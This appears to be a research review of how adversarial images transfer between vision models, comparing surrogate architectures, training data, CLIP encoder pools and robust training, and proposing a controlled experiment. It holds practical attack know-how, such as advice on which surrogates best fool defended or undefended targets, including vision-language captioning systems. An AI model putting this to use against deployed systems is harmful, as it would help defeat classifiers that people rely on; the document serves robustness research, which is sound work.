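Images built on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time but ResNet-56 only 13.0%, although both targets are CNNs. With PGD alone, the rates were 17.9% and 4.3%. The table shows transfer rates in percent, averaged over three ViTs, two BiT models and two ResNets, with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns.

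| Surrogates | ViTs | BiT models | ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTs | – | 49.7 | 15.7 |
| BiT models | 10.6 | – | 8.3 |
| ResNets | 6.8 | 17.0 | – |

The ViTs fooled the BiT models about three times as often as the ResNets did. Averaged over both directions, transfer was about 30% between ViTs and BiT models, 13% between BiT models and ResNets, and 11% between ViTs and ResNets. The order was the same on CIFAR-100. On these two datasets, attacks transferred much more between models that shared pre-training than between models that shared an architecture family.

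However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. ResNet-56 and ResNet-164 are small networks built for 32×32-pixel images, while the pre-trained networks probably took enlarged copies as input, so the two groups may differ in resolution as well as size. The BiT models may also be easy targets on CIFAR-10, since adversarial examples made on the ResNets fooled them more often than they fooled the ViTs.

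Sharing the ViT's pre-training also gave BiT-50x1 almost no advantage as a surrogate in the reverse direction. Attacks made on BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 5.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for attacks made on ResNet-56. If training on the same pictures produces the same weaknesses, we would expect some benefit in both directions. However, the larger BiT-101x3 reached 13.7%, and BiT models are generally poor surrogates, which could hide a benefit.

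The order changes on ImageNet, where adversarial images transferred more often between the BiT models and the ResNets than between the BiT models and the ViTs, in both directions. The ImageNet ResNets were also trained on a large set of full-sized photographs. This result fits the explanation that the CIFAR-10 ResNets differed from the other models because of their training data, but it fits equally well with the explanation that they differed because they were unusually small.

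### Changing only the data

Some experiments keep the surrogate's architecture fixed and change only its training data. In one of the smaller tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the surrogate was always VGG-16, and it learned from either 10% or all of CIFAR-10's training pictures. Using all the pictures cut the robust accuracy of ResNet-56 from 22.6% to 4.8% and that of ViT-B-16 from 79.9% to 46.8%. (The paper's text gives the last figure for ViT-L-16, but its table gives it for ViT-B-16.)

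Attacks made with a CNN that had no pre-training thus fooled a pre-trained ViT about half the time once the CNN had enough training images. Like the gain from pre-training the ViT surrogate in the same series, this shows that a surrogate has to learn the task well. It doesn't show that two equally good networks have different weaknesses because they were trained on different images.

Testing how differences in training data affect transfer requires separate training sets of similar size. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the handwritten-digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial images transferred substantially less well between networks with separate training sets than between networks with the same one. Bortsova and colleagues knew of no later study that had followed this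 up, and most studies had trained the surrogate and target on exactly the same images.

Bortsova and colleagues did follow it up, on three medical tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, classifying chest X-rays, and detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. They varied whether the surrogate and target were trained on the same data, shared an architecture, and started from ImageNet pre-training or random weights. They also tuned the perturbation size to make the attack transfer as well as possible while remaining hard to see.

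Attacks were considerably less successful when the surrogate and target were trained on different data, and the drop was larger when their architectures also differed. This experiment is better evidence for the data view than the CIFAR-10 comparison because it changed the data deliberately. But it supports *matching* the target's data, and varied data helps an attacker who doesn't know the target's data only if it makes a close match more likely. To defend against such attacks, Bortsova and colleagues recommend that medical systems not rely only on public datasets and standard pre-trained networks.

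Pre-training had the opposite effect. It could increase transfer dramatically, even between different architectures, and the increase was larger on tasks where pre-training improved performance more. Bortsova and colleagues had predicted an increase because pre-trained networks retain some of what they learned from ImageNet and so resemble one another. This agrees with the high transfer from ViTs to BiT models on CIFAR-10. But the link with performance could also mean that better-trained networks transfer better whatever data they learned from. Pre-training the surrogate and the target on unrelated datasets would help distinguish these explanations.

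Training on unusual data may also make a surrogate worse against nearly every target. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that a surrogate trained on ordinary data has gradients closer to those of targets in general than one trained on altered data, even when the target wasn't trained on ordinary data. Their finding that altered training data produced worse surrogates is consistent with this, though it concerns surrogates used alone. If the hypothesis is right, adding surrogates trained on unusual data helps an attack only if the added variety outweighs their weaker individual transfer.

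### One architecture, two objectives

The best controlled comparison of objectives comes from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Its attack, dSVA, uses two surrogates, DINO and MAE, both ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet images without labels. DINO was trained by contrastive learning, in the paper's broad sense of the term, and MAE by masked reconstruction. Wu and colleagues chose DINO over its successor, DINOv2, because DINOv2 was trained on a far larger dataset.

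dSVA doesn't compute a new attack for every picture. It trains a generator, a separate network that takes in a picture and produces an adversarial version in one pass. The generator sees ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures once and learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MAE}}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity between a surrogate's internal values for the original picture and for the adversarial one, so lowering it makes the surrogate process the two pictures differently. These values are the self-attention keys from a late layer of DINO and the self-attention queries from a late layer of MAE. The attack gives more weight to the patches that the surrogate attends to most. The budget is 10, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

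Wu and colleagues tested 1,000 images on 12 normally trained networks and six adversarially trained CNNs. The table shows their average results in percent. The last row is for CDA, an older generator-based attack, applied to a ViT-B/16 trained with labels.

| Surrogate | Attack | Six CNNs | Five transformers and hybrids | MLP-Mixer | Six adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | dSVA | 78.8 | 45.9 | 78.8 | 63.1 |
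| MAE | dSVA | 83.4 | 48.1 | 56.6 | 46.3 |
| DINO and MAE | dSVA | 91.7 | 63.6 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| ViT with labels | CDA | 84.7 | 63.6 | 80.6 | 61.1 |

The objective affects which targets the images fool. MAE did much better than DINO against ResNet-50 (78.1% versus 57.6%), while DINO did much better against MLP-Mixer and most of the adversarially trained CNNs. The attack used different internal values from each surrogate, which may account for some of the difference, but the architecture and the pictures were the same.

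Attacking with both surrogates beat the better single-surrogate attack on all 12 ordinary targets, by 2 to 18 points. The gain over the average of the two single-surrogate attacks was 13.7 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two objectives complement each other, because contrastive learning captures overall shape and masked reconstruction captures local texture.

The gain could also come from adding any second surrogate. Wu and colleagues didn't test two DINO networks trained from different starting weights, or DINO together with the ViT that learned from labels. The shape-and-texture explanation doesn't fit all the results either. If MAE depends more on local texture, it should do relatively well against CNNs and badly against transformers, but it beat DINO on Swin-B, a transformer, by 47.4% to 33.1%.

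It isn't clear that self-supervised networks make better surrogates than networks trained on labels. When Wu and colleagues ran dSVA on a ViT trained on labels, it did worse than either DINO or MAE on every target. But the same kind of ViT did much better with CDA. It matched the DINO and MAE pair on the transformers and hybrids, and over all 12 ordinary targets it averaged 75.6%, compared with 79.5% for the pair and about 66% for each self-supervised network alone. dSVA seems to suit self-supervised networks better than those trained on labels.

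The five transformer and hybrid targets are Swin-B, MaxViT, PiT, Visformer and LeViT. All of them shrink the grid of patches with depth or use convolutions, so none is a plain ViT. The result therefore shows good transfer from two plain ViTs to networks that are partly like CNNs, but it doesn't cover transfer to other plain ViTs, which have been the hardest targets to fool with attacks made on CNN surrogates.

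### Pools of CLIP surrogates

CLIP is a training method whose image encoder (the part that turns a picture into a vector) can be a CNN or a ViT. Researchers have published many CLIP models trained on different collections of captioned pictures. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used these models to test much larger and more varied sets of surrogates than most attacks use.

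X-Transfer looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every picture. At each step it lowers the similarity between clean and altered pictures, averaged over $k$ encoders:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the vector that encoder $i$ produces, and the budget is 12. The attack picks the $k$ encoders afresh at every step from a larger pool. It chooses those with the highest score

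$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the loss on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has picked it, and $n$ is the total number of picks. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern doesn't yet fool the encoder well, so the score favours encoders that resist the attack or that it has rarely used.

The targets were nine CLIP encoders outside the pools, tested on eight image datasets. Huang and colleagues define success as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Average success was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Most of the gain was therefore reached with 16 encoders. It came mainly from the pool rather than the method of choosing encoders, since picking them at random gave 66.9%.

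These pools vary in architecture, training images, number of images and details of the objective, and the larger pools also use more encoders per step. The gain therefore can't be credited to any one kind of variety. Huang and colleagues argue that varied data is important, citing the several collections that produced the ten encoders the attack picked most often. This is weak evidence because the pool was already varied and the score is based on how hard encoders are to fool rather than how much they differ from each other.

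Architecture and training data are also confounded within the pools. Every ResNet was trained on one of two collections, of about 12 and 15 million captioned images, while most of the ViTs and ConvNeXts were trained on hundreds of millions or billions. Huang and colleagues report that attacks made on ResNet encoders transfer poorly to ViT encoders, while attacks made on ViTs can transfer to ResNets. They attribute this to architecture, but the amount of data the surrogates were trained on could equally explain it.

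They did find that a surrogate's training images affect how the perturbation looks. Perturbations built on encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resembled such images. The choice of images used to *build* the perturbation mattered little, as replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes, lowered average success only from 69.2% to 65.4%. But the effect of training data on a perturbation's appearance doesn't prove that mixing surrogates trained on different data improves transfer.

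Varied surrogates didn't help every attack. ETU, an earlier attack designed for CLIP, reached 49.8% with one surrogate and 48.2% when Huang and colleagues used its loss function with the pool of 16. ETU's loss evidently couldn't make use of the extra surrogates, so researchers who tested only ETU might have concluded that variety is useless.

The surrogates didn't need to share the target's training objective either. Meta-UAP, which used three CNNs trained on ImageNet labels, scored 50.8% against the CLIP targets, slightly more than X-Transfer with a single CLIP surrogate. The comparison is rough because Meta-UAP had more surrogates and Huang and colleagues used existing perturbations for some of the older attacks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that most of CLIP's weaknesses are specific to CLIP.

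The pools also helped against systems that describe images in words. With the pool of 64 instead of one surrogate, the relative loss in caption quality on MSCOCO rose from 18.9% to 64.1% for BLIP2 and from 9.4% to 29.6% for LLaVA-7B. Both systems learn to generate text, so their overall objective differs from CLIP's, but both use an image encoder trained by CLIP's method. This makes the result a weaker test of transfer between objectives than it first appears.

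### From CLIP to ordinary classifiers

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, tested transfer from CLIP to classifiers trained on labels. Their attack, UnivIntruder, is universal and targeted, meaning that a single pattern should make a classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to any image. The attacker needs the names of the target's classes and a public image dataset, which may differ a lot from the target's training data.

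The attack uses CLIP as a stand-in for the target model. It measures how CLIP's image vector changes when the pattern is added, and how CLIP's text vector changes when the chosen class name replaces a description of the original picture. It then adjusts the pattern until the first change points in the same direction as the second, and away from the names of the other classes. Comparing changes instead of the vectors themselves should cancel out some peculiarities of the public pictures. Random shifts, rotations and resizing keep the pattern from depending too closely on CLIP.

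In tests on 85 models, the highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10, 98.2% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. Even as best cases, these are remarkable for a targeted attack that uses the same pattern for every image. A surrogate evidently doesn't need the target's training set or objective if it has learned enough about the same classes.

This seems to conflict with the medical results, where different data weakened the attacks considerably. Scale may explain the difference. CLIP was trained on so many images that it probably detects most of the patterns a narrower classifier uses, whereas two medical networks trained on separate, smaller datasets may each use patterns that the other doesn't. But scale alone can't be enough, because the BiT models on CIFAR-10 were trained on far more images than the ResNets, and attacks made with them still seldom fooled the ResNets.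 Xu and colleagues also designed their attack specifically for CLIP, which may explain much of its success.

### Data compared with architecture and robust training

A short search found no experiment that ranks training data against both architecture and robust training. Bortsova and colleagues came closest by varying data, pre-training and architecture together, but they didn't compare ordinary surrogates with robust ones. Their study first appeared a few months before the vision transformer, so it probably compared only CNN architectures. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng and colleagues list training objectives among the influences on a network's weaknesses, but their four groups of surrogates don't separate models by data or by task. Hwang and colleagues compared training regimes that differed in data, augmentation and supervision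 all at once.

A direct test would need models that differ in one respect at a time. Training a CNN and a ViT on each of two separate image sets, with either labels or captions, and with or without adversarial training, would produce sixteen models. Measuring how well attacks transfer between every pair, in both directions, would show how much each difference lowers transfer. Attacking pairs of these models together would then show whether the differences that lower transfer most also make the best surrogate combinations.

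## Why studies disagree about architecture and robustness

Hwang and colleagues found that changing a network's architecture alters it more than retraining it does. Zheng and colleagues advise attackers to mix ordinary and robust models before mixing CNNs and ViTs. They could both be right, even though their rankings seem opposed, because they compared different things. Two large studies that tested whether robust surrogates help against ordinary targets got opposite results, which are harder to reconcile.

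### Two rankings of different things

The similarity score compares two networks and doesn't depend on which other surrogates the attacker has. The removal test by Zheng and colleagues measures how much less effective one particular attack becomes without a group of its surrogates. That loss can be small because the removed surrogates contributed little, or because the remaining ones do the same job, as ConvNeXt-T may have done for the missing ViT. So removing one kind of model may cause only a small loss even when the two kinds have low similarity.

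The two groups also meant different things by training. Hwang and colleagues left robust networks out of their main comparison because no robust ImageNet model was accurate enough to compare fairly with the other 69. Their ranking therefore puts architecture above ordinary differences in training, such as data augmentation and the type of supervision. The two groups' findings are consistent if adversarial training matters more than architecture and architecture matters more than augmentation.

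Hwang and colleagues ran one small test with robust models, in an appendix, using five ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods. The average similarity between these networks was 3.15, or a transfer rate of about 23%, compared with 3.27 (26%) for ImageNet ResNet-50s with different training regimes. They conclude that different methods of adversarial training change a network about as much as other training techniques do.

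All five networks were robust, so the test shows only how much robust networks differ from each other. It isn't evidence against advising attackers to put robust training first, because that advice depends on how robust networks compare with ordinary ones.

The five networks are probably also more alike than their score of 3.15 indicates. The score relies on the attack nearly always working on the network it was built for, and Hwang and colleagues warn that this may not hold after adversarial training. If an attack fools a robust network only half the time, two identical copies of that network score $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ instead of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A transfer rate of 23% is then nearly half of the 50% maximum, while a rate of 26% between ordinary networks is about a quarter of their maximum of nearly 100%.

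The appendix therefore doesn't show which of the two rankings is right. That would require comparing ordinary networks with robust ones on the same scale used to compare CNNs with ViTs. Data from Awad and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind.

### Robust surrogates with a large budget

Awad and colleagues trained robust versions of 36 CNNs and ViTs and used some of them in transfer tests on ImageNet. The surrogates were four small networks (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), each in an ordinary and a robust version. The targets were eight larger networks (seven CNNs and ViT-B/16), also in both versions. The tests used 2,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16.

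Awad and colleagues chose MIG, an attack that adds momentum to integrated gradients, because it transfers between CNNs and ViTs better than PGD does. At each step, MIG averages the surrogate's gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies the average by the pixel values.

Lower target accuracy on the adversarial images means a stronger attack. Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones reduced the accuracy of ordinary targets from 32.88% to 26.58% and that of robust targets from 48.09% to 13.16%. The robust version of a surrogate produced the stronger attack in 27 of the 32 pairs with an ordinary target and in all 32 pairs with a robust target.

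The next table breaks these averages down by family, using the results for individual pairs. All figures are target accuracy in percent. The ViT columns are less reliable because they come from only one surrogate, while the CNN columns come from three.

| Targets | Clean images | Ordinary CNN surrogates | Robust CNN surrogates | Ordinary ViT surrogate | Robust ViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
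| Seven ordinary CNNs | 77.5 | 27.3 | 22.2 | 41.1 | 34.3 |
| Ordinary ViT-B/16 | 83.8 | 52.4 | 34.7 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| Seven robust CNNs | 63.8 | 46.7 | 9.0 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| Robust ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 19.3 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

(The paper's text gives 11.95% for the robust ViT against the robust ViT, but its table gives 6.90%. The 11.95% is the table's figure for a pair of DenseNets.)

An attacker using ordinary CNNs as surrogates can lower an ordinary ViT's accuracy by another 17.7 points by switching to robust CNNs, or by another 18.5 points by switching to an ordinary ViT. Robust training and a matching architecture are therefore about equally useful against this target. Against the robust ViT, switching to robust CNNs lowers accuracy by another 35.6 points, while switching to an ordinary ViT lowers it by only 6.6.

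The results for CNN targets are similar. For an attacker who starts with an ordinary ViT, a robust ViT gains 6.8 points against ordinary CNNs, and a set of ordinary CNNs gains 13.8. Against robust CNNs, the robust ViT gains 25.6 points and the ordinary CNNs gain 2.7. So training mattered far more than architecture against robust targets, and architecture mattered at least as much as training against ordinary ones. This is probably the main reason a study of ordinary models would put architecture first and one in which nearly half the targets are robust might not.

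Architecture also matters among robust surrogates. Attacks from robust CNN surrogates lower the accuracy of robust CNN targets by 14.8 points more than attacks from the robust ViT do. When the target is the robust ViT, the robust ViT surrogate lowers accuracy by 12.4 points more than the robust CNNs do. An attacker using only robust surrogates would therefore still want both CNNs and ViTs.

A CNN's design can matter more than robust training. Attacks made with the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the average accuracy of the eight ordinary targets to 22.8%, lower than attacks made with the robust versions of DenseNet-121 (23.6%), MobileNetV2 (28.2%) and ViT-Tiny (34.9%). EfficientNet-B0 had some advantage, since two of the eight targets belong to the EfficientNet family and a third, MobileNetV3, borrows from it.

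Most of the five pairs in which the ordinary surrogate outperformed the robust one also involved closely related architectures, including DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny and ViT-B/16. Two ordinary networks of nearly the same design presumably share many fragile features, some of which a robust surrogate would miss.

### What a symmetrical score would hide

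The transfer rate is roughly the accuracy a target loses divided by its clean accuracy, though this estimate is, if anything, slightly too low. By this measure, attacks transfer from ordinary CNNs to ordinary ViTs at a rate of 37% and in the other direction at 47%, for an average of 42%. They transfer from ordinary CNNs to robust CNNs at 27% and in the other direction at 71%, for an average of 49%.

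A score that averages the two directions, like the one Hwang and colleagues use, would therefore rate an ordinary CNN as slightly more similar to a robust CNN than to a ViT. Architecture would still appear to matter more than robustness, even with robust models included. But the average hides a 44-point difference between the two directions, because robust CNN surrogates do very well against ordinary CNNs while ordinary CNN surrogates do badly against robust ones.

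These numbers are only a substitute for a proper similarity score, because the surrogates were smaller than the targets and Awad and colleagues didn't test each pair of networks in both directions. But they show that the same set of models could produce both rankings.

### Does low clean accuracy inflate the effect?

Some of the errors counted in these figures occur without any attack. On average, the eight robust targets classified 64.3% of the clean images correctly, and the ordinary targets classified 78.3% correctly.

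This can't explain why robust surrogates did better than ordinary ones, because both attacked the same targets on the same images. Clean accuracy was 64.3%. Attacks from ordinary surrogates lowered it by 16.2 points, and attacks from robust surrogates lowered it by 51.2 points, about three times as much. That ratio doesn't depend on the clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy does affect the claim by Awad and colleagues that robust surrogates are even stronger against robust targets (13.16% accuracy left) than against ordinary ones (26.58%). The ordinary targets' clean accuracy was 14 points higher. Attacks from robust surrogates lowered it by 51.7 points, almost exactly the same drop as for robust targets. As a share of clean accuracy, the losses are 66% for ordinary targets and 80% for robust ones, so some of the difference remains on that measure.

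A shared training recipe is a more serious concern. Awad and colleagues trained all the robust models, using one procedure for the CNNs and another for the ViTs, but took the ordinary models pretrained from a public collection. The robust CNN surrogates and targets therefore shared an optimizer, learning-rate schedule and image preprocessing. The main results of Hwang and colleagues show that differences in ordinary training can reduce transfer a good deal, so a shared recipe could increase it. The very low 9.0% between robust CNNs may be partly due to this. The recipe matters less for attacks on ordinary targets, because those were trained differently from the robust surrogates.

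Awad and colleagues attribute the transfer to the features that robust networks use. For a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that mattered most to the robust DenseNet-121 outlined the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Damaging an animal's outline might well confuse many networks. But a few pictures can't establish that explanation, which should also hold against ordinary targets at any budget. The next study disagrees on that point.

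### The case for matching the target

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that an attacker does best by matching the defender's choice, using a robust surrogate against a robust target and an ordinary one against an ordinary target. Their evidence covers nine attacks and 181 models, including 163 targets, making it much broader than the test by Awad and colleagues.

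The robust models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. Using all of them as surrogates would have taken too much compute, so Fenaux and colleagues picked the least robust, the middle and the most robust model for each dataset. The perturbation budget was 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, and an attack succeeded if it caused any error. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of surrogate raised the targets' error above their error on clean images, averaged over the nine attacks.

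| Targets | Ordinary surrogates | Least robust | Middle | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |

On ImageNet, ordinary surrogates beat the best of the three robust surrogates by 25.05 points against ordinary targets but lost to the weakest by 1.71 points against robust targets. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gaps were 49.20 and 4.61 points.

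A lead of only 1.71 points doubled the effect of the attack, because the attack otherwise added so little error to robust targets. The gain from a robust surrogate is larger for better attacks. VNI-FGSM, a version of MI-FGSM that also uses gradients from around the current image, added 1.67 points of error to robust ImageNet targets with ordinary surrogates and 8.07 with the middle robust surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the added error rose from 3.40 to 17.19 points. No attack with ordinary surrogates added more than 4.61 points on CIFAR-10, so a benchmark limited to ordinary surrogates would make robust models look considerably safer than they are.

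Fenaux and colleagues then treat the choice of model as a game in which the attacker tries to cause errors and the defender tries to avoid them. The total error for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, in percent and including mistakes on clean images, is as follows.

| | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Robust surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the attacker and defender choose their models in secret, neither can do best by always choosing the same one. A defender who always used a robust model would always face a robust surrogate and have an error rate of 36.41%. Using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time makes the attacker indifferent between the two surrogates and lowers the error rate to 36.07%. A defender who announces the choice loses this 0.34-point advantage. Announcing the choice raised the defender's error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of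 attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points.

Despite these small drawbacks, the argument for matching is strong. To choose the right surrogate, the attacker needs to know only whether the target is defended, not how it is designed. The principle is also consistent with other evidence. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred best between closely related models, and Bortsova and colleagues found that matching the target's training data helped on medical images. On this view, variety among surrogates helps only by making it more likely that one of them matches the target.

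The same calculation gives an attacker a rule for targets of unknown type. Let $q$ be the share of likely targets that are ordinary. An ordinary surrogate is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{G_R}{G_O + G_R}$$

where $G_O$ is the advantage of an ordinary surrogate on ordinary targets and $G_R$ the advantage of a robust surrogate on robust targets. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet these are 23.32 and 6.40 points, so the threshold is about 22%. On CIFAR-10 it is about 20%. Unless defended models are very common, then, an attacker limited to one kind of surrogate at these budgets should use ordinary ones.

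The game's main weakness as a guide to building ensembles is that the attacker may switch between ordinary and robust surrogates from one attack to the next but may not attack both together. The game therefore doesn't test whether a single image built on both would work nearly as well against each target as an image built on the matching surrogate.

### Possible reasons for the opposite results

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but they disagree about ordinary targets. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates gained 6.3 points in the study by Awad and colleagues and lost at least 25 in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, a difference too large to be chance. Springer and colleagues' earlier results with a slightly robust ResNet-50 agree with those of Awad and colleagues. The set-ups differed in several ways at once.

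| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of the attack | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Budget the robust models were built or rated for | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attack | MIG | nine others | nine others |
| Goal | any error | any error | any error |
| Ordinary and robust surrogates share a design | yes | no | no |

The size of the attack (its budget) relative to what the surrogate can withstand seems the most promising explanation. A robust model is hard to fool at the budget it was trained for, so an attack of that size may not produce an image that fools the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues tested under these conditions, since their budgets of 4 and 8 are the ones at which RobustBench ranks its models. Awad and colleagues attacked with a budget of 16, eight times the training budget. A direct PGD attack with a budget of 5 already reduced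 the accuracy of their four robust surrogates to between 3.8% and 8.1%, so the surrogates had almost no resistance left at 16.

This would also explain why robust surrogates gained 35 points against robust targets in one study but only 2 to 3 in the other on the same dataset. At a budget of 4, no surrogate could gain much against models built to resist such attacks. But a larger budget isn't enough by itself to make robust surrogates better. On CIFAR-10, the budget was twice that on ImageNet, yet robust surrogates fell even further behind on ordinary targets, perhaps because the CIFAR-10 models were built to withstand larger perturbations.

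*Strength of adversarial training.* Strength has an effect separate from the budget's, since a strongly robust surrogate may do worse than a slightly robust one on ordinary targets even when the budget is large. Springer and colleagues saw this in their main tests against CNNs at a budget of 16. The trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity that Zhang and colleagues describe would explain it.

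Fenaux and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that a surrogate's degree of robustness doesn't predict its success. They ranked the remaining defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, took one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance, but the test could just as easily miss a real relationship. More importantly, all the surrogates and targets were defended models, so the test doesn't show how well slightly robust surrogates work against ordinary targets.

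A better clue comes from LGV, one of the nine attacks, which first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes some of a robust model's robustness. With LGV, the most robust ImageNet surrogate added 31.9 points of error on ordinary targets, compared with 38.9 for ordinary surrogates. With the other eight attacks, it added an average of only 4.7 points.

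LGV also kept some of the advantage on robust targets, where the retrained surrogate added 4.1 points and ordinary ones added 1.9. A slightly robust surrogate should behave roughly this way, doing nearly as well as an ordinary one on ordinary targets and better on robust ones. The retrained surrogates may therefore still be slightly robust, but this is a guess because nobody measured their robustness, which would be easy to do.

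The choice of attack changes the size of these effects more than their direction. Ordinary surrogates worked better against ordinary ImageNet targets with all nine attacks, and on CIFAR-10 with eight. The exception, SSAH, was also among the weakest attacks. MIG wasn't among the nine and may suit robust surrogates. But Springer and colleagues saw a larger benefit from slight robustness with a quite different attack, so MIG can't be the whole explanation.

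The comparison by Fenaux and colleagues may have favoured ordinary surrogates in another way. Where possible, they used the ordinary surrogates that each attack's designers had specified, but they used the same three robust surrogates for every attack. So a robust surrogate could do worse because of its architecture or because the attack had been tuned on other models. Such tuning is unlikely to account for a difference of 25 points, though, since all three robust surrogates did similarly badly. Awad and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two versions of the same network.

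Both studies counted any error as success, so the attack goal can't explain why they disagree. It could still affect how much to trust the result at a budget of 16, where a perturbation may cause errors just by degrading the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that, with this budget and goal, even plain PGD on a robust Swin-B succeeded 68.0% to 95.6% of the time on four target models. The paper also includes targeted tests at 16 to control for bias from the untargeted goal.

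Degradation probably does not explain everything, because Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates also improved targeted attacks, which would seldom succeed by degrading the image alone.

The most likely explanation is that a robust surrogate helps against ordinary targets when it is only slightly robust and the attack is much larger than it can withstand, and hurts when neither condition holds. But the studies varied both conditions together. The studies where robust surrogates helped used weak adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 16, while the one where they hurt used strong adversarial training and a budget of 4 or 8.

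### An experiment to separate the factors

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* comes close to the needed experiment. It compares robust and ordinary models of the same architecture at a budget of 4, and it also varies the budget and the goal. The ordinary classifiers are ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. But its classifier tests attack only one surrogate at a time, so they can't show which mixture is best. Its robust models also come from RobustBench, which collects models from many groups, so the robust and ordinary versions of an architecture may differ in more than adversarial training.

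A full test would start with CNNs and ViTs trained on the same images with recipes as similar as possible. Awad and colleagues found that their CNN recipe made ViTs less accurate, so finding one that suits both would take some work. Each family would need three levels of adversarial training (none, a very small budget such as 0.5, and a budget of 4), for a total of six kinds of model.

Comparing one model of each kind wouldn't be enough, because a difference caused by random starting weights could be mistaken for an effect of architecture or robustness. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained 102 copies of the CNN VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, used two as surrogates and attacked the other 100. The two surrogates differed only in their starting weights, yet their adversarial images transferred noticeably differently. Training five surrogates of each kind from different starting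 weights would give some idea of this variation. The targets should be other designs from the same families, so that no surrogate attacks a nearly identical model.

The attack would then use sets of equal size, so that no set wins merely by having more surrogates. With four in each, the main comparison needs these sets:

| Set | Surrogates |
|---|---|
| $S_0$ | four ordinary CNNs |
| $S_A$ | two ordinary CNNs and two ordinary ViTs |
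| $S_R$ | two ordinary CNNs and two robust CNNs |
| $S_{AR}$ | one ordinary CNN, one ordinary ViT, one robust CNN and one robust ViT |

If $A(S)$ is the success rate of a set against one kind of target, then $A(S_A)-A(S_0)$ is the gain from mixing architectures and $A(S_R)-A(S_0)$ the gain from mixing training types. The interaction between them is

$$I = A(S_{AR}) - A(S_A) - A(S_R) + A(S_0)$$

A positive $I$ would mean that the two kinds of variety make each other more useful, and a negative $I$ would mean that they partly substitute for each other, as one might expect if robust CNNs already transfer well to ViTs.

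The comparison also needs a set of four ordinary ViTs and a set of four robust CNNs. If the four robust CNNs beat the mixed set of two ordinary and two robust models, the gain came from better surrogates, not from mixing. The removal test by Zheng and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't compare a mixed set with a set of the same size containing only one kind of model.

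Each set of surrogates should be tested at budgets of 4 and 16, using at least two attack methods and both targeted and untargeted goals. The attacker should scale the surrogates' gradients to the same length before averaging them, since robust networks may otherwise have almost no influence. Only pictures that every target classifies correctly should count. Testing random noise of the same size would show how many errors occur without an attack. Results should also be reported separately for each kind of target.

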